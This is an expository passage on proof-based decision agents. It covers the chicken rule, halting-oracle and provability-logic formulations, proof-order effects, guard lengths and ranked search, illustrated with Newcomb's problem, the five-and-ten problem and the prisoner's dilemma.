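It also defines the best action relative to S. If S proves a utility for every action, the action with the highest utility is optimal according to S, and the agent takes it. This definition doesn't depend on the length of proofs or the order in which the agent finds them. According to *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the definition agrees with intuition even though the world is deterministic and contains the agent, because the oracle puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach".

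Nobody can run the agent, because it needs a halting oracle. Slepnev was trying to define what optimization means for an agent inside its world, not to design a good optimizer.

### Could the agent do without the rule?

A reader proposed dropping the first step. The agent would find utilities as before, ignore any action that S proves it will not take, and choose the best of the rest. Nesov answered that what S proves would then determine the decision. If S proves A() = 1, the agent returns 1, even if nothing in its reasoning recommends that action. Nesov called this fatalist decision-making, in which the agent asks "What do the laws of nature say I'm going to do?" instead of what it should do. The chicken rule guarantees that the agent considers every action and that the moral arguments it finds determine its choice.

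The reader had hoped for an agent that could prove its own decision, but later realized that such a proof would make the second step "explode", because once S proves A() = 1, it also proves every utility for action 2.

Benson-Tilsen credits Nesov with the rule and shows that, for agents whose search order is simple and known to them, it is the only way to guarantee optimal behavior. But Benson-Tilsen does not find the rule wholly satisfactory, because it works by sabotaging the agent's knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent with the rule would want to keep it, and hard to see how to extend the rule to agents that reason with probabilities.

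Another objection is that the rule guards only against proofs about the action itself. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent in the five-and-ten problem that pictures a number immediately before selecting it and at no other time. A brain scan showing the agent picturing a 5 therefore reveals that it will take the 5. If S contains the scan and the connection between picture and choice, S proves that the agent does not take the 10, and the rule applies. If S contains the scan but cannot prove the connection, the rule does not apply, and the agent has to work out what follows from taking the 10 in a world where it has already pictured a 5.

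### A consistent theory for every action

Nesov at first thought the model seemed "to crack a long-standing problem in counterfactual reasoning", since it constructs alternative worlds from a theory of the actual one. Adding the axiom A() = a to S produces a contradiction exactly when S proves A() ≠ a. The chicken rule ensures that a sound S never does, so for each action a, the theory S plus A() = a is consistent and describes a world in which the agent takes that action. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box and receives 1,000,000 in one theory, and takes two and receives 1,000 in the other. Both theories are consistent, although only the first is true.

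Usually, someone who supposes something false has to decide which other beliefs to give up. One commenter noted that people who suppose Al Gore won the 2000 US presidential election drop the belief that George W. Bush won Florida, not the belief that 271 is more than 266. The commenter suggested that the agent rank its beliefs, start from the supposition, add the beliefs in order, and discard any that led to a contradiction. For A() = a, it would add what it knows about the rest of the world before its own source code. Slepnev liked the idea but did not know how to separate the rest of the world from the agent. The chicken rule makes that separation unnecessary, because the supposition A() = a does not contradict anything in S, including the agent's source code.

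Nesov later found the construction less interesting, because replacing every A() in the world with an equivalent program that S cannot analyze has much the same effect. But that requires finding every place where the world depends on the agent, which the theories were supposed to make unnecessary. The chicken rule avoids this search by making the agent unpredictable to S, which affects all those places at once. Nesov thought this might still be useful, but it was unclear how someone who can only study an agent, not change its behavior, could do the same.

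### Agents as formulas of arithmetic

In February 2012 Nisan, the reader who had discussed axioms of maximization with Nesov, wrote out the proofs for agents that are formulas of arithmetic instead of programs. A formula can express provability in PA directly, so it needs no oracle, and the diagonal lemma lets it refer to itself.

The world is a function U that returns a pair of payoffs, one for each player. The agent is a function of two inputs, the number that encodes U and an index that tells the agent which player it is. It chooses C or D as follows:

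- If PA proves that it chooses one of them, it chooses the other.
- Otherwise, if there are numbers a > b such that PA proves that C yields a and D yields b, it chooses C.
- Otherwise it chooses D.

Nisan assumed throughout that PA remains consistent when one adds the axiom that PA is consistent. Under this assumption, the first line never applies. In a one-player problem where C yields a and D yields b, the agent then chooses C exactly when a > b.

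The next result concerns a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent fills both roles. The two players have different indices, so PA has to prove that they make the same move. Call this sentence E. Nisan's first proof used Löb's theorem, and in outline it goes as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves E. Then PA proves that, for each player, cooperating yields the payoff for mutual cooperation and defecting yields the payoff for mutual defection.
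2. If the first line of the definition does not apply to either player, both cooperate, because PA proves that cooperating is better. So E is true.
3. If it applies to one player, then either PA is inconsistent or PA proves that it is. In both cases it applies to the other player too and gives the same move, because both players check the two options in the same order. So E is true again.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, which gives PA ⊢ □E → E. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E.

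Both players therefore cooperate. Slepnev noted that an agent that treats its options alike should not need Löb's theorem here, but Nisan's agent defaults to D and chooses C only if it finds a proof. Nisan later proved this result without Löb's theorem.

Because of the asymmetry, Nisan also had to check the game with the labels exchanged, so that choosing D is the cooperative move. The agent correctly chooses D in that game too. This was harder to prove, because one must show both that D is better and that PA has no proof in favor of C, and it remained a conjecture for a while.

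Nisan first described part of the construction as computable but withdrew this claim after a reader's question. If the agent were computable, PA would prove which option it chooses, and the results above depend on PA not proving this.

Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, a set of slides, reduces the idea to two sentences. Someone offers the agent chocolate. The sentence A is true if the agent says yes, and U is true if it gets chocolate. The agent says yes exactly if PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate:

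A ↔ □(A → U).

If the offer is sincere, then U ↔ A. PA proves A → U, so A is true and the agent gets its chocolate.

Suppose the agent gets chocolate only if it says no, so that U ↔ ¬A. Then A → U is equivalent to ¬A, and the definition becomes A ↔ □¬A. The agent says yes exactly if PA proves that it says no. This is the chicken rule, which here follows from the definition without being added to it. Like Gödel's sentence G, ¬A is equivalent to its own unprovability, so PA does not prove ¬A if PA is consistent. In that case A is false, and the agent says no and gets the chocolate.

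According to Slepnev, programs with a provability oracle are equivalent to such formulas, and programs that search proofs up to a fixed size are "almost" equivalent. A version in modal logic, which has a symbol for provability but none for numbers, gives the same results and can be computed.

### Utilities that are real numbers

In its last step, the halting-oracle agent compares utilities. This is easy for whole numbers and fractions, but *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (January 2012) points out that it fails for real numbers. If ordinary programs compute two real numbers, a halting oracle can determine whether they are equal by checking whether a search for a difference ever stops. But the world program may itself call the oracle, and comparing real numbers computed with those calls can require a stronger oracle.

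A second difficulty is that real numbers have no standard notation. Every whole number has its own numeral, which the agent can require theorems to use, but a real number may appear under a name whose value depends on the agent's action. In the extreme case, S proves A() = 1 → U() = U() and A() = 2 → U() = U(), and the agent can't use these theorems to determine which action is better.

The post's solution is to search for lower bounds. For t steps, the agent enumerates proofs of sentences of the form

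A() = a → U() ≥ u,

where u is a fraction in standard notation. It then takes the action with the highest u. As with the 2010 agent, acting on the theorem makes its premise true, so if S is sound, the agent gets at least u. In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search therefore leads it to take one box.

A commenter objected that if the best utility is irrational, no fraction is the highest provable bound, so the result depends on t. The reply was that the agent doesn't need the highest bound. If one action yields π and no other can yield more than 3, the agent only needs to prove that the first yields at least 3.1.

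The commenter then suggested removing the limit t. The agent would prove an upper and a lower bound on the utility of each action, tighten them, and act once the intervals no longer overlap. This fails in Newcomb's problem if S quickly proves A() ≠ 1. The agent may then conclude that one box yields exactly 0 and two boxes yield exactly 1,000, so it takes both boxes, which makes A() ≠ 1 true. The chicken rule would prevent this, so the agent needs either that rule or a time limit. The interval method also requires the actions to have different utilities, because the intervals for equal utilities always overlap.

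Slepnev welcomed the lower bounds but wanted to remove their time limit, since the oracle had been introduced to avoid one. He wondered whether an agent could compare actions without naming any utilities, by proving that whatever one-boxing yields, two-boxing yields less. He thought this exact form did not work and that there might be a proof that no such form does.

### Agents that check their actions in a different order

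In March 2013, *A problem with "playing chicken with the universe"* raised an objection involving two agents that play a prisoner's dilemma and differ only in how they apply the rule. One first checks whether PA proves that it won't cooperate, and the other first checks whether PA proves that it won't defect. Since PA is sound, neither agent ever triggers the rule, so one might expect the difference not to matter.

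The objection uses models of PA, which are structures in which PA's axioms hold. PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model. The ordinary natural numbers are one model, but because PA does not prove its own consistency, there are others in which "PA is inconsistent" is true. These contain extra numbers, larger than all the ordinary ones, and one of them plays the role of a proof of 0 = 1. In such a model, "PA proves P" is true for every P, so the chicken rule fires at the first action an agent checks.

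Suppose that two agents each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that an agent defects if it fails in its second step.

1. In a model where PA is inconsistent, the first agent cooperates and the second defects. The first gets 0 and the second gets 3.
2. Everything PA proves is true in this model. So the only utility that PA can prove for the first agent's cooperation is 0, and the only one it can prove for the second agent's defection is 3.
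3. Defecting always pays at least 1, so the first agent never prefers to cooperate. It defects.
4. If the second agent found a utility for both of its actions, it would defect because PA had proved that this yields 3. But the first agent defects too, so the second would get 1, and PA would have proved something false. So the second agent fails, and defects.

Each agent gets 1. Two agents that check their actions in the same order would cooperate and get 2 each, as in Nisan's result. Step 3 of Nisan's proof relies on this shared order.

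One commenter preferred the search for lower bounds, which needs no chicken rule, and proposed a way to remove its time limit. A stronger oracle would run a machine that can keep revising its output forever, and would report the value the machine finally settles on. With this oracle, the agent could search all theorems of the form A() = a → U() ≥ u and take the action with the highest u, or return an error if there is no highest. The reply was that this agent would always return an error. Suppose PA proves that the agent returns an error. Then PA also proves that the agent takes none of the ordinary actions, so it proves every lower bound for each of them. There is then no highest bound, so the agent returns an error. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent returns an error. The commenter conceded this and saw no way to fix the proposal without something equivalent to the chicken rule.

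The commenter also suggested that the agent go through all theorems of PA, instead of asking about its actions one at a time, and take the first action that a theorem rules out. If two agents go through the theorems in different orders, this helps only when PA proves that the first such theorem would give both of them the same move. Otherwise some model of PA again has one cooperating and the other defecting. The objection applies to any version of the rule, because there is always a model of PA in which PA proves everything, and if the two agents act differently in that model, PA cannot prove that they act alike.

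## Proof order and stopping rules in agents without an oracle

An agent without an oracle can check only finitely many proofs before it acts. The order in which it lists proofs and the rule that ends its search determine which ones it checks. Two agents with the same axioms and preference can therefore act differently.

### The same theorems in a different order

In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov considers an agent in Newcomb's problem that uses a contrived inference system. Suppose the agent reads theorems from a list, stops as soon as it has a moral argument for each action, and takes the action with the higher utility. Its programmer has put two sentences at the top of the list:

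- A() = 1 → U() = 0
- A() = 2 → U() = 1,000

After these come all the theorems of S, in order of proof length.

The agent reads two sentences and takes both boxes. This makes the premise of the first sentence false, so the list still contains only theorems of S. If the programmer had started the list with A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000, the agent would have taken one box, and the list would have been just as correct.

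The opening sentences must list the correct utility for the chosen action, but the utilities they list for the other actions only have to be lower. If the first sentence were A() = 1 → U() = 50,000,000, for example, the agent would take one box and get 1,000,000, so the sentence would be false. With a suitable list, a programmer can lead the agent to any action. Nesov concludes that an inference system must be correct and also "natural", in the sense that the intended arguments come before the spurious ones.

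With a provability oracle, one can calculate exactly how the order affects the action, as Benson-Tilsen does for agents that check utilities in a fixed order, like the one that took the 5 in the five-and-ten problem. If S proves any wrong utility for an action, it proves them all, so the agent always records either the true utility or the first one on that action's list, and the rest of the order doesn't matter.

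Ties aside, an agent with two actions takes the worse one exactly when the first utility it checks for the better action is lower than two other numbers: the true utility of the worse action, and the first utility it checks for the worse action. In Newcomb's problem, this gives:

| Checked first for one box | Checked first for two boxes | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | both boxes |
| 500 | 0 | one box |
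| 2,000 | 5,000 | one box |

The top row follows by the same use of Löb's theorem as in the five-and-ten problem. If S refutes one-boxing, the agent records 0 for one box and either 500 or 1,000 for two, so it takes both. That argument fails in the middle row, where the agent would record 500 for one box and might record 0 for two, so S cannot derive that the agent takes both.

The chicken rule is a search order of this kind, in which the agent checks whether each action yields infinite utility before it checks any other value. S can prove that an action yields infinity only by proving that the agent doesn't take it, and the agent would then record infinity and take that action. Starting with the highest possible utility, if there is one, also works. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that checks 1,000,000 first for both actions takes one box.

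Without an oracle there is no such simple formula, because S would have to prove which of many long proofs the search reaches first.

### Three stopping rules in Newcomb's problem

Suppose the agent goes through proofs in order of length. Suppose also that the shortest proof that taking two boxes yields 1,000 has 450 symbols, and the shortest proof that taking one box yields 1,000,000 has 500.

Slepnev's 2010 agent searches for proofs up to a fixed bound N and takes the action with the highest utility it has proved. With N = 500, it finds the proofs for both actions and takes one box. With N = 470, it finds only the proof for two boxes, so it takes both boxes and gets 1,000. The two versions have the same axioms, preference and proof order, and differ only in N. Raising N above 500 does not change the action.

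An agent that stops at the first moral argument for each action needs no fixed bound N. If it finds no misleading proof first, it stops at 500 symbols and takes one box. But if S has a proof of A() = 1 → U() = 0 with fewer than 500 symbols, the agent stops with a utility of 0 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, so it takes both boxes. The fixed-bound agent with N = 500 avoids this error because it would go on to find the intended proof and prefer the higher utility.

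A third kind of agent also stops collecting moral arguments once it has one for each action, but before acting it keeps searching for a while to see whether S refutes any of its actions.

| Stopping rule | What the designer must supply | Result in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Search to a fixed bound, take the maximum | a bound N | one box if N is at least 500; both boxes if N is from 450 to 499 |
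| Stop at the first moral argument for each action | nothing | one box, unless an argument that one box yields less than 1,000 comes first |
| Stop at the first, but keep checking | a function that sets the length of the check | one box, if the check is long enough to expose a conflict with the intended proofs |

Commenters on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* had already debated early stopping in 2010. They could not show that two agents using the fixed-bound search cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with slightly unequal payoffs. Nesov suggested that the agent cooperate as soon as it has proved one utility for cooperating and a lower one for defecting.

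Slepnev objected that early stopping makes the agent harder to predict, because the other player must prove that the agent reaches a specific proof before it stops, not just that the proof exists. The reply was that one can check whether any shorter proof leads to a different action. This check is finite and doesn't require S to prove its own consistency, but it does require a particular proof, or at least its length. An argument by Löb's theorem assumes only that some proof exists, so it gives no length to check up to.

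One participant conjectured that agents that act on the first such comparison would still cooperate with near-copies with different time limits. Slepnev found this very hard to believe, and nobody in the discussion proved it.

### Nesov's finite diagonal step

Nesov's 2012 post takes its method from the halting problem. If a program could predict whether any given program halts, another program could run this predictor on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts, so no such predictor can exist. An agent can use the same trick against a limited predictor it can simulate, such as its own search for proofs.

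Before acting on a moral argument, the agent searches proofs up to some length G, the guard length. If it finds a proof of A() ≠ a for some action a, it returns a. This is a bounded version of the chicken rule, which an ordinary program can carry out.

To choose G, let L be a length that covers the intended proofs for both actions (500 in the example). An agent that has read all proofs of up to L symbols has an argument for each action, so it will have decided by then. Setting G = L therefore keeps it from predicting its own action before it decides. But this may not exclude every spurious argument, because a proof of A() = 1 → U() = 0 might not contain A() ≠ 1 as a line, and the shortest refutation of action 1 might be longer than L.

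A guard a little over twice the length solves this. Set G = 2L + c, where c is the number of symbols it takes to combine two conflicting arguments.

1. Suppose S proves A() = 1 → U() = 0 in at most L symbols.
2. The intended proof shows A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000, also in at most L symbols.
3. Write one proof after the other and add a few lines: if A() = 1, then U() is both 0 and 1,000,000, which is impossible, so A() ≠ 1. The whole proof has at most 2L + c symbols.
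4. The guard covers this length. So the agent finds this refutation, or an earlier one, and returns the action that S has refuted.
5. S has then proved something false, so it is not sound.

The same reasoning applies to action 2 and to any other wrong utility. So if S is sound, only moral arguments with the correct utilities have proofs of up to L symbols, and the agent takes one box.

Consistency of S is enough here, although Nesov assumes soundness. It is not enough for the agent with an oracle. The guard is a finite search, so S can prove each step of the agent's run. If the agent returned a refuted action a, S would prove both A() = a and A() ≠ a.

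With L = 500 and c = 50, the guard length is 1,050. In an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10^849 strings of length 500 and about 10^1784 of length 1,050, so doubling the length roughly squares the number of strings to search. Nesov considers the result the same guarantee an oracle gives, except that the designer has to know L.

### When the guard changes the length of the proofs

A commenter, endoself, objected that L might not stay fixed. The guard length is part of the agent's code, so changing it can change the length of proofs about the agent. If a designer measures L and then sets the guard to 2L + c, L may grow as a result. Endoself thought that for some agents no guard would be long enough.

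Writing L(G) for the length of the intended proofs when the guard length is G, the derivation needs

G ≥ 2·L(G) + c.

This is easy to satisfy in the original Newcomb program. The intended proofs don't involve analyzing how A() works, although the sentences they prove contain its source code, including the number G. Raising G from 1,050 to 10,500 adds only one decimal digit wherever G appears, so L grows by only a few symbols.

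But a world program could read G from the agent's code and perform a useless calculation before paying out as usual. If the calculation is so long that no proof of the payoff has fewer than G symbols, L(G) is at least G. No guard length then satisfies the condition, even though the payoffs still depend only on the agent's action.

Nesov agreed that this could happen. In the post's example, L doesn't depend on the guard. In general, the argument works only if L remains an upper bound after the designer uses it to set the guard length.

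### Guarding against knowledge of a prediction

The same method can keep an agent from learning too early what another program does. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, a weak predictor plays Newcomb's problem with a much more powerful agent. The agent can run the predictor's entire program and learn the prediction. Whatever the prediction is, taking both boxes then appears to yield 1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor has to expect this and leaves the second box empty. The agent gets 1,000, although a less thorough agent might have got 1,000,000.

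Nesov proposed changing both the predictor and the agent. The predictor uses its limited resources to look for a proof that the agent takes one box, and predicts two boxes if it finds none. The agent runs its own search for at most M steps, and takes both boxes if it proves in that time that the predictor expects one box.

If the system is sound and the predictor has proved that the agent takes one box, then the agent does take one box. The agent therefore cannot have proved within M steps that the predictor expects one box. It may still be able to prove that the predictor expects one box *if* the agent takes one box, and a moral argument needs only this conditional. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma relies on the same distinction, since "if I cooperate, so does my opponent" may be provable while the agent is deciding, as long as "I cooperate" is not.

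Dai objected that a simulation of the predictor amounts to a proof of its prediction. The proof's length is proportional to the predictor's running time, so an agent that searches far enough must find it. Nesov answered that the agent doesn't search that far, because M is very small compared with what the agent could do and the agent acts once it has the conditional statement. Deciding early may also keep the agent simple enough for the weak predictor to predict.

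Nesov had not proved the two programs would behave this way, and listed the proof as an open problem. Dai also wanted to know how an agent could tell which parts of the world it should keep itself from predicting. Nesov thought the agent might keep itself from predicting all sorts of facts, provided it could still predict them given an assumption about its own action.

### Slepnev's search without a preset limit

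Eleven days after Nesov's post, Slepnev published *A model of UDT without proof limits*, which removes the need to know L in advance. The agent measures L during its search and uses the result to decide how much longer to look for refutations:

```
def A():
    go through proofs in order of length until there is
        a moral argument A() = a → U() = u_a for each action a
    L = length of the longest proof used
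    for each proof p of at most f(L) symbols:
        if p proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a:
            return a
    return the action with the highest u_a
```

Slepnev suggests f(L) = 10^L steps, but a step cannot mean trying a single string. An alphabet of 50 symbols has 50^L strings of length L, so trying 10^L strings would not even cover the proofs that the agent has already read.

In his example, the agent chooses between 5 and 10, and action 2 yields 10. Suppose the agent's first argument for action 2 is the spurious A() = 2 → U() = 0. Let K be the length of the intended proof that action 2 yields 10.

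1. A proof has to state its conclusion, and this conclusion contains the code of U(). So L is likely to be larger than the length of that code.
2. The world program is simple, so the intended proof is not much longer than its code. K is therefore far below 10^L.
3. Together the two proofs give A() ≠ 2 in at most L + K + c symbols, where c is again the cost of combining them.
4. This is less than 10^L, so the agent finds a refutation and returns an action that S has refuted. A sound S rules this out.

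The agent therefore finds only the intended arguments, compares 5 with 10, and takes the 10. The general condition is f(L) ≥ L + K + c. If L is 200, K is 4,000 and c is 50, the check has to cover at least 4,250 symbols. Even f(L) = L² would be enough, and 10^200 is far more than needed. According to Slepnev, similar proofs work for Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma with equal payoffs.

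If S is sound, the check never finds a refutation, but it still matters because proofs in S are about the agent's code, which includes the check. This answers one reader's objection that the check does nothing useful when it finds a refutation. With the check in place, a consistent S cannot refute any action within f(L) symbols, so a spurious argument that relies on such a refutation must have a longer proof than it might have without the check. S still proves false-premise implications about the actions the agent doesn't take, for instance by tracing the run, but that trace includes the whole check, which makes it too long for the agent to find.

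Another reader suggested f(L) = L + 1. This stops any argument that first proves A() ≠ a, because the part of the argument up to A() ≠ a is itself a proof of A() ≠ a with fewer than L symbols. Slepnev agreed that this should work in practice. A fast-growing function was mainly for reassurance, but it also made it easier to prove things about the agent, and it covers spurious arguments that conflict with the intended ones but don't contain a refutation.

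### Where the longer check fails

Slepnev expected the agent to fail if a spurious proof was exponentially shorter than the intended one. A short world program can require a very long proof, since a loop of `10**1000` rounds takes only a few characters to write. If S can find the result only by following every round, K is more than 10^1000. If the agent stops at a spurious proof of 300 symbols, its check covers 10^300 symbols and never reaches the intended proof. The long calculation in Slepnev's later example of a spurious proof creates the same kind of gap between proof lengths.

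The gap causes a failure only if S also has a short spurious proof that the check doesn't catch. Suppose the loop comes before a line that always returns 10, and S can quickly prove that the program returns either 5 or 10. Then A() = 2 → U() = 0 still leads to a short refutation of action 2, since 0 is not a possible payoff. To avoid this, the spurious proof would have to use a utility that S cannot quickly exclude, such as 0 in a world where the loop determines whether the agent gets 10 or 0. Slepnev thought someone could probably construct a harmful example but had not found one. In Eisenstat's counterexample, PA proves a misleading implication and does not prove the opposite one at all, but that agent has no check for refutations.

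The agent also fails if S proves no utility for one of the actions. It keeps searching for a moral argument that S can't prove, so it never acts. An agent with a fixed bound would at least finish its search and return something.

Slepnev also acknowledged that the argument for good behavior depends on how the world program is written. If we replace U() with another program that returns the same value, it may no longer hold. He did not consider this a defect, because two programs without input can return the same number and still pose different decision problems.

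### Padding the proofs

The length of a theorem's proof depends on the notation and on what counts as a proof. For example, a system S′ could have the same axioms and rules as S but also require any proof that contains the formula U() = 1,000,000 to end with 10,000 stars. A program can easily check this requirement, and S′ proves exactly the same theorems as S.

In S, the fixed-bound agent with N = 500 takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In S′, the intended proof for one box has 10,500 symbols, so the agent finds only the proof for two boxes, takes both and gets 1,000. No other short proof could lead it to take one box. This agent always receives the utility it has proved, so it would need a proof that mentions 1,000,000, and every such proof contains the stars.

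A designer who measured L in S would set the length of Nesov's guard to 1,050. But the refutation in step 3 of that derivation contains the padded formula and has more than 10,000 symbols in S′, so the guard no longer excludes a spurious argument for one box. Whether the agent then goes wrong depends on whether S′ has a short proof of such an argument.

Slepnev's agent handles this change better because it scales its check to the length of the proof it finds. If the padded proof is its first argument for one box, L is at least 10,500 and the check is correspondingly longer. If it stops at a spurious proof of only 100 symbols, its check still covers 10^100 symbols, far more than it needs to reach the padded proof. Someone would have to add about 10^100 stars to defeat the check. A faster-growing f raises this number, but for any computable f, one can define a system with even more padding.

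To delay the harmful proofs by padding them, a designer would have to anticipate every equivalent way of writing A() ≠ 1. Suppose the designer requires extra stars in every proof that contains A() ≠ 1, so that refutations come late in the search. S can still express the same refutation as A() = 1 → 0 = 1 and derive any utility for action 1 from it, without ever writing A() ≠ 1.

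## Ranked search and default actions

Padding cannot mislead an agent with a provability oracle, because the oracle's answers don't depend on the length of proofs. The agent still has to ask its questions in some order, and it needs something to do if S proves nothing useful. Ranked search starts with the best outcome and works down:

```
def A():
    for u in utilities, from highest to lowest:
        for a in actions, in a fixed order:
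            if proves("A() = a → U() = u"):
                return a
    return default
```

The agent first checks whether any action provably yields the highest utility. If none does, it moves on to the next-highest utility, and it acts on the first theorem it finds. If S proves no utility for any action, the agent returns a default action that its programmer chose in advance.

The three-step agent with a halting oracle needs a provable utility for every action before it chooses, whereas ranked search needs only one theorem. If S is sound, the ranked-search agent gets the utility it has proved, as the 2010 agent does.

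Slepnev had described an agent of this kind by November 2014, in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. His version collects all provable implications and then picks the one with the best outcome, settling ties in favor of the earliest action. This gives the same action as searching from the top of the ranking. Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to turn such a program into a formula.

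### The agent as a formula of provability logic

Fallenstein starts with a world that pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent that looks only for the 10:

```
def A():
    if proves("A() = 1 → U() = 10"):
        return 1
    if proves("A() = 2 → U() = 10"):
        return 2
    return 2
```

The second check makes no difference, since the default is also action 2. Write a for "A() = 1" and u for "U() = 10". From the code of the two programs, PA proves

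- u ↔ a (the world),
- a ↔ □(a → u) (the agent).

With programs and numbers removed, these lines are in the language of provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb). GL has letters for sentences, the usual connectives, and □ with its three rules and Löb's theorem. GL proves a formula without letters exactly when PA proves its translation into arithmetic.

The second line has the same form as the formula for Slepnev's chocolate agent. As with the sincere offer, PA proves a → u, so a is true and the agent takes action 1.

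If every letter on the right side of an equation of this form is inside a □, the equation has a solution, and all its solutions are provably equivalent. The agent's equation meets this condition because the agent learns about the world only by checking what S proves. The world's equation doesn't have to meet it, because the world can run the agent directly.

If the world pays 10 only for action 2, the agent's equation becomes a ↔ □¬a, as it did when the agent got chocolate only for saying no. The same equation results if the world never pays 10. One can solve it in stages:

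1. Suppose S is inconsistent. S then proves everything, so □¬a is true, and so is a.
2. Suppose S is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. At this stage, □P counts as true if P was true at stage 1. Since ¬a was false there, □¬a is false, and so is a.
3. At each later stage, □P counts as true if P was true at every earlier stage. Since ¬a was false at stage 1, a stays false.

The actual truth value of a is the one it settles on, so the agent takes action 2 in both worlds. Since a is true only at the stage where S is inconsistent, the solution is a ↔ □⊥. This calculation is finite, so an ordinary computer can determine what the agent does, although the agent itself needs an oracle.

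For full ranked search with two actions and two outcomes, let g mean that the better outcome occurs, and let ¬a mean that the agent takes action 2. If the agent tries action 1 first and its default is action 2, Slepnev gives the formula

a ↔ □(a → g) ∨ (¬□(¬a → g) ∧ □(a → ¬g)).

The agent takes action 1 if S proves that action 1 leads to the better outcome. It also takes action 1 if S proves that action 1 leads to the worse outcome and does not prove that action 2 leads to the better one. If the default is action 1, the last part changes:

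a ↔ □(a → g) ∨ (¬□(¬a → g) ∧ (□(a → ¬g) ∨ ¬□(¬a → ¬g))).

The agent now also takes action 1 when S proves none of the four implications.

With m actions and n outcomes, the agent may ask up to mn questions, which have 2^(mn) possible combinations of answers. Two actions and three outcomes already give 64. Fallenstein's general method builds the formula for each action by listing the combinations for which the program returns that action.

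### Why the agent needs no separate chicken rule

In the comments on his post, Slepnev noticed that the chicken rule had disappeared and could not remember why they had needed it. Fallenstein pointed out that the 2011 agent looks for only one utility per action. Without the chicken rule, that agent might accept a low, spurious utility for a good action. Ranked search asks about the highest utility first, which changes the effect of a refutation:

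1. Suppose S proves A() ≠ a for some action a.
2. Then S proves that a yields any utility whatsoever, including the highest one on the list.
3. The search therefore ends while the agent is still asking about the highest utility. The agent returns a, or an action it tried earlier that also provably yields the highest utility.
4. If S is sound, the agent actually gets the highest utility.

Abram Demski, another commenter, called this an implicit chicken rule, because a proof that the agent won't take an action makes that action look as good as possible.

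The implicit rule is weaker than the explicit one. In the five-and-ten problem, if the agent tries action 1 (the 5) first, a proof of A() ≠ 1 would make it return 1, so a sound S contains no such proof. If the agent tries action 2 first, S proves from the world program that the answer to the first question is yes. S therefore proves A() = 2, and also the spurious A() = 1 → U() = 10. The agent takes action 2 in either case, but S can prove this only when the agent tries action 2 first.

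Slepnev had written that spurious implications were unprovable for his agent. Fallenstein used this example to correct him, pointing out that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious implications. Slepnev accepted the correction.

A designer who wants the stronger rule can put an unattainable utility at the top of the list, as Benson-Tilsen does with infinity.

Ranked search needs a highest utility to start from. If there are infinitely many utilities, the search might never get past the ones that no action provably yields. Demski also thought that an explicit chicken rule was still useful for agents using conditional probabilities, because conditioning on an action with probability 0 would mean dividing by zero.

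### How the order of actions can cost the agent 5

Fallenstein's dichotomy assumes that S can prove the utility of each action. Eisenstat's counterexample violates this assumption because action 1 has utility 10 if S is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 always has utility 5.

Suppose S is sound, and therefore consistent. Action 1 would then yield a utility of 10, but S can't prove its own consistency, so it can't derive this utility from the world program alone. The result of a ranked search over the utilities 10, 5 and 0 depends on which action it tries first.

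**Action 1 first.**

1. If S were inconsistent, the answer to the first question would be yes, and the agent would return 1 and get 0. S can prove this conditional: □⊥ → (A() = 1 and U() = 0).
2. Suppose S proved A() = 1 → U() = 10. With line 1, it would prove that it is not inconsistent, which a consistent S cannot do. So the answer is no.
3. Since action 2 pays 5, a proof of A() = 2 → U() = 10 would refute action 2. The agent would then return 2, making the refutation false. A sound S has no such proof.
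4. The agent moves on to utility 5. Action 1 never pays 5, so a proof that it does would refute action 1. By line 1, S would again have proved its own consistency. So the answer is no.
5. S proves A() = 2 → U() = 5 from the world program. The agent returns 2 and gets 5.

**Action 2 first.**

1. If S were inconsistent, the answer to the first question would be yes, and the agent would return 2. So S proves □⊥ → A() = 2.
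2. A proof of A() = 2 → U() = 10 would refute action 2 and, with line 1, prove that S is consistent. So the answer is no.
3. S proves A() = 1 → U() = 10 by cases. If S is inconsistent, the agent takes action 2, so the premise is false. If S is consistent, action 1 pays 10.
4. The agent returns 1. Since S is in fact consistent, the agent gets 10.

The two agents have the same formal system, world program and ranking of utilities. They differ only in what they would do if S were inconsistent. The agent that tries action 2 first would then avoid action 1, so a proof in S can leave out the case in which action 1 yields utility 0. One half of the proof by cases follows the world program. The other half, which helps the agent here, holds only because the agent doesn't take the action, which makes the premise false.

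When the agent tries action 1 first, S even proves A() = 1 → U() = 0. S can prove that if S is consistent, the answers in lines 2 and 4 are no. So S proves that the agent takes action 1 only if S is inconsistent, in which case U() = 0. The agent never acts on this theorem because it finds the 5 first.

With an explicit chicken rule, the outcome still depends on order. The three-step agent gets 5 here if it checks for a refutation of action 1 first, and 10 if it checks for a refutation of action 2 first.

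### When an action has no provable utility

In some worlds, no order of actions helps. Let R be a sentence that S can neither prove nor refute, even with added assumptions about S's consistency. Suppose action 1 yields a utility of 10 if R is true and 0 if R is false, while action 2 yields 5. S then does not prove any utility value for action 1.

The three-step agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* fails in this world, although S proves that action 2 yields a utility of 5. The reader who suggested recording a utility of 0 instead reasoned that "no value being privileged, it averages out to 0". With that change, the agent takes action 2. Ranked search also takes action 2, since it skips an action without a provable utility if S proves a utility for some other action.

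But counting unprovable utilities as 0 makes the choice depend on where zero is on the utility scale. If we subtract 100 from every utility, action 1 yields −90 or −100 and action 2 yields −95, so the outcomes keep the same ranking. An agent that counts action 1's unprovable utility as 0 now prefers action 1, while ranked search still takes action 2 because it uses only the ranking.

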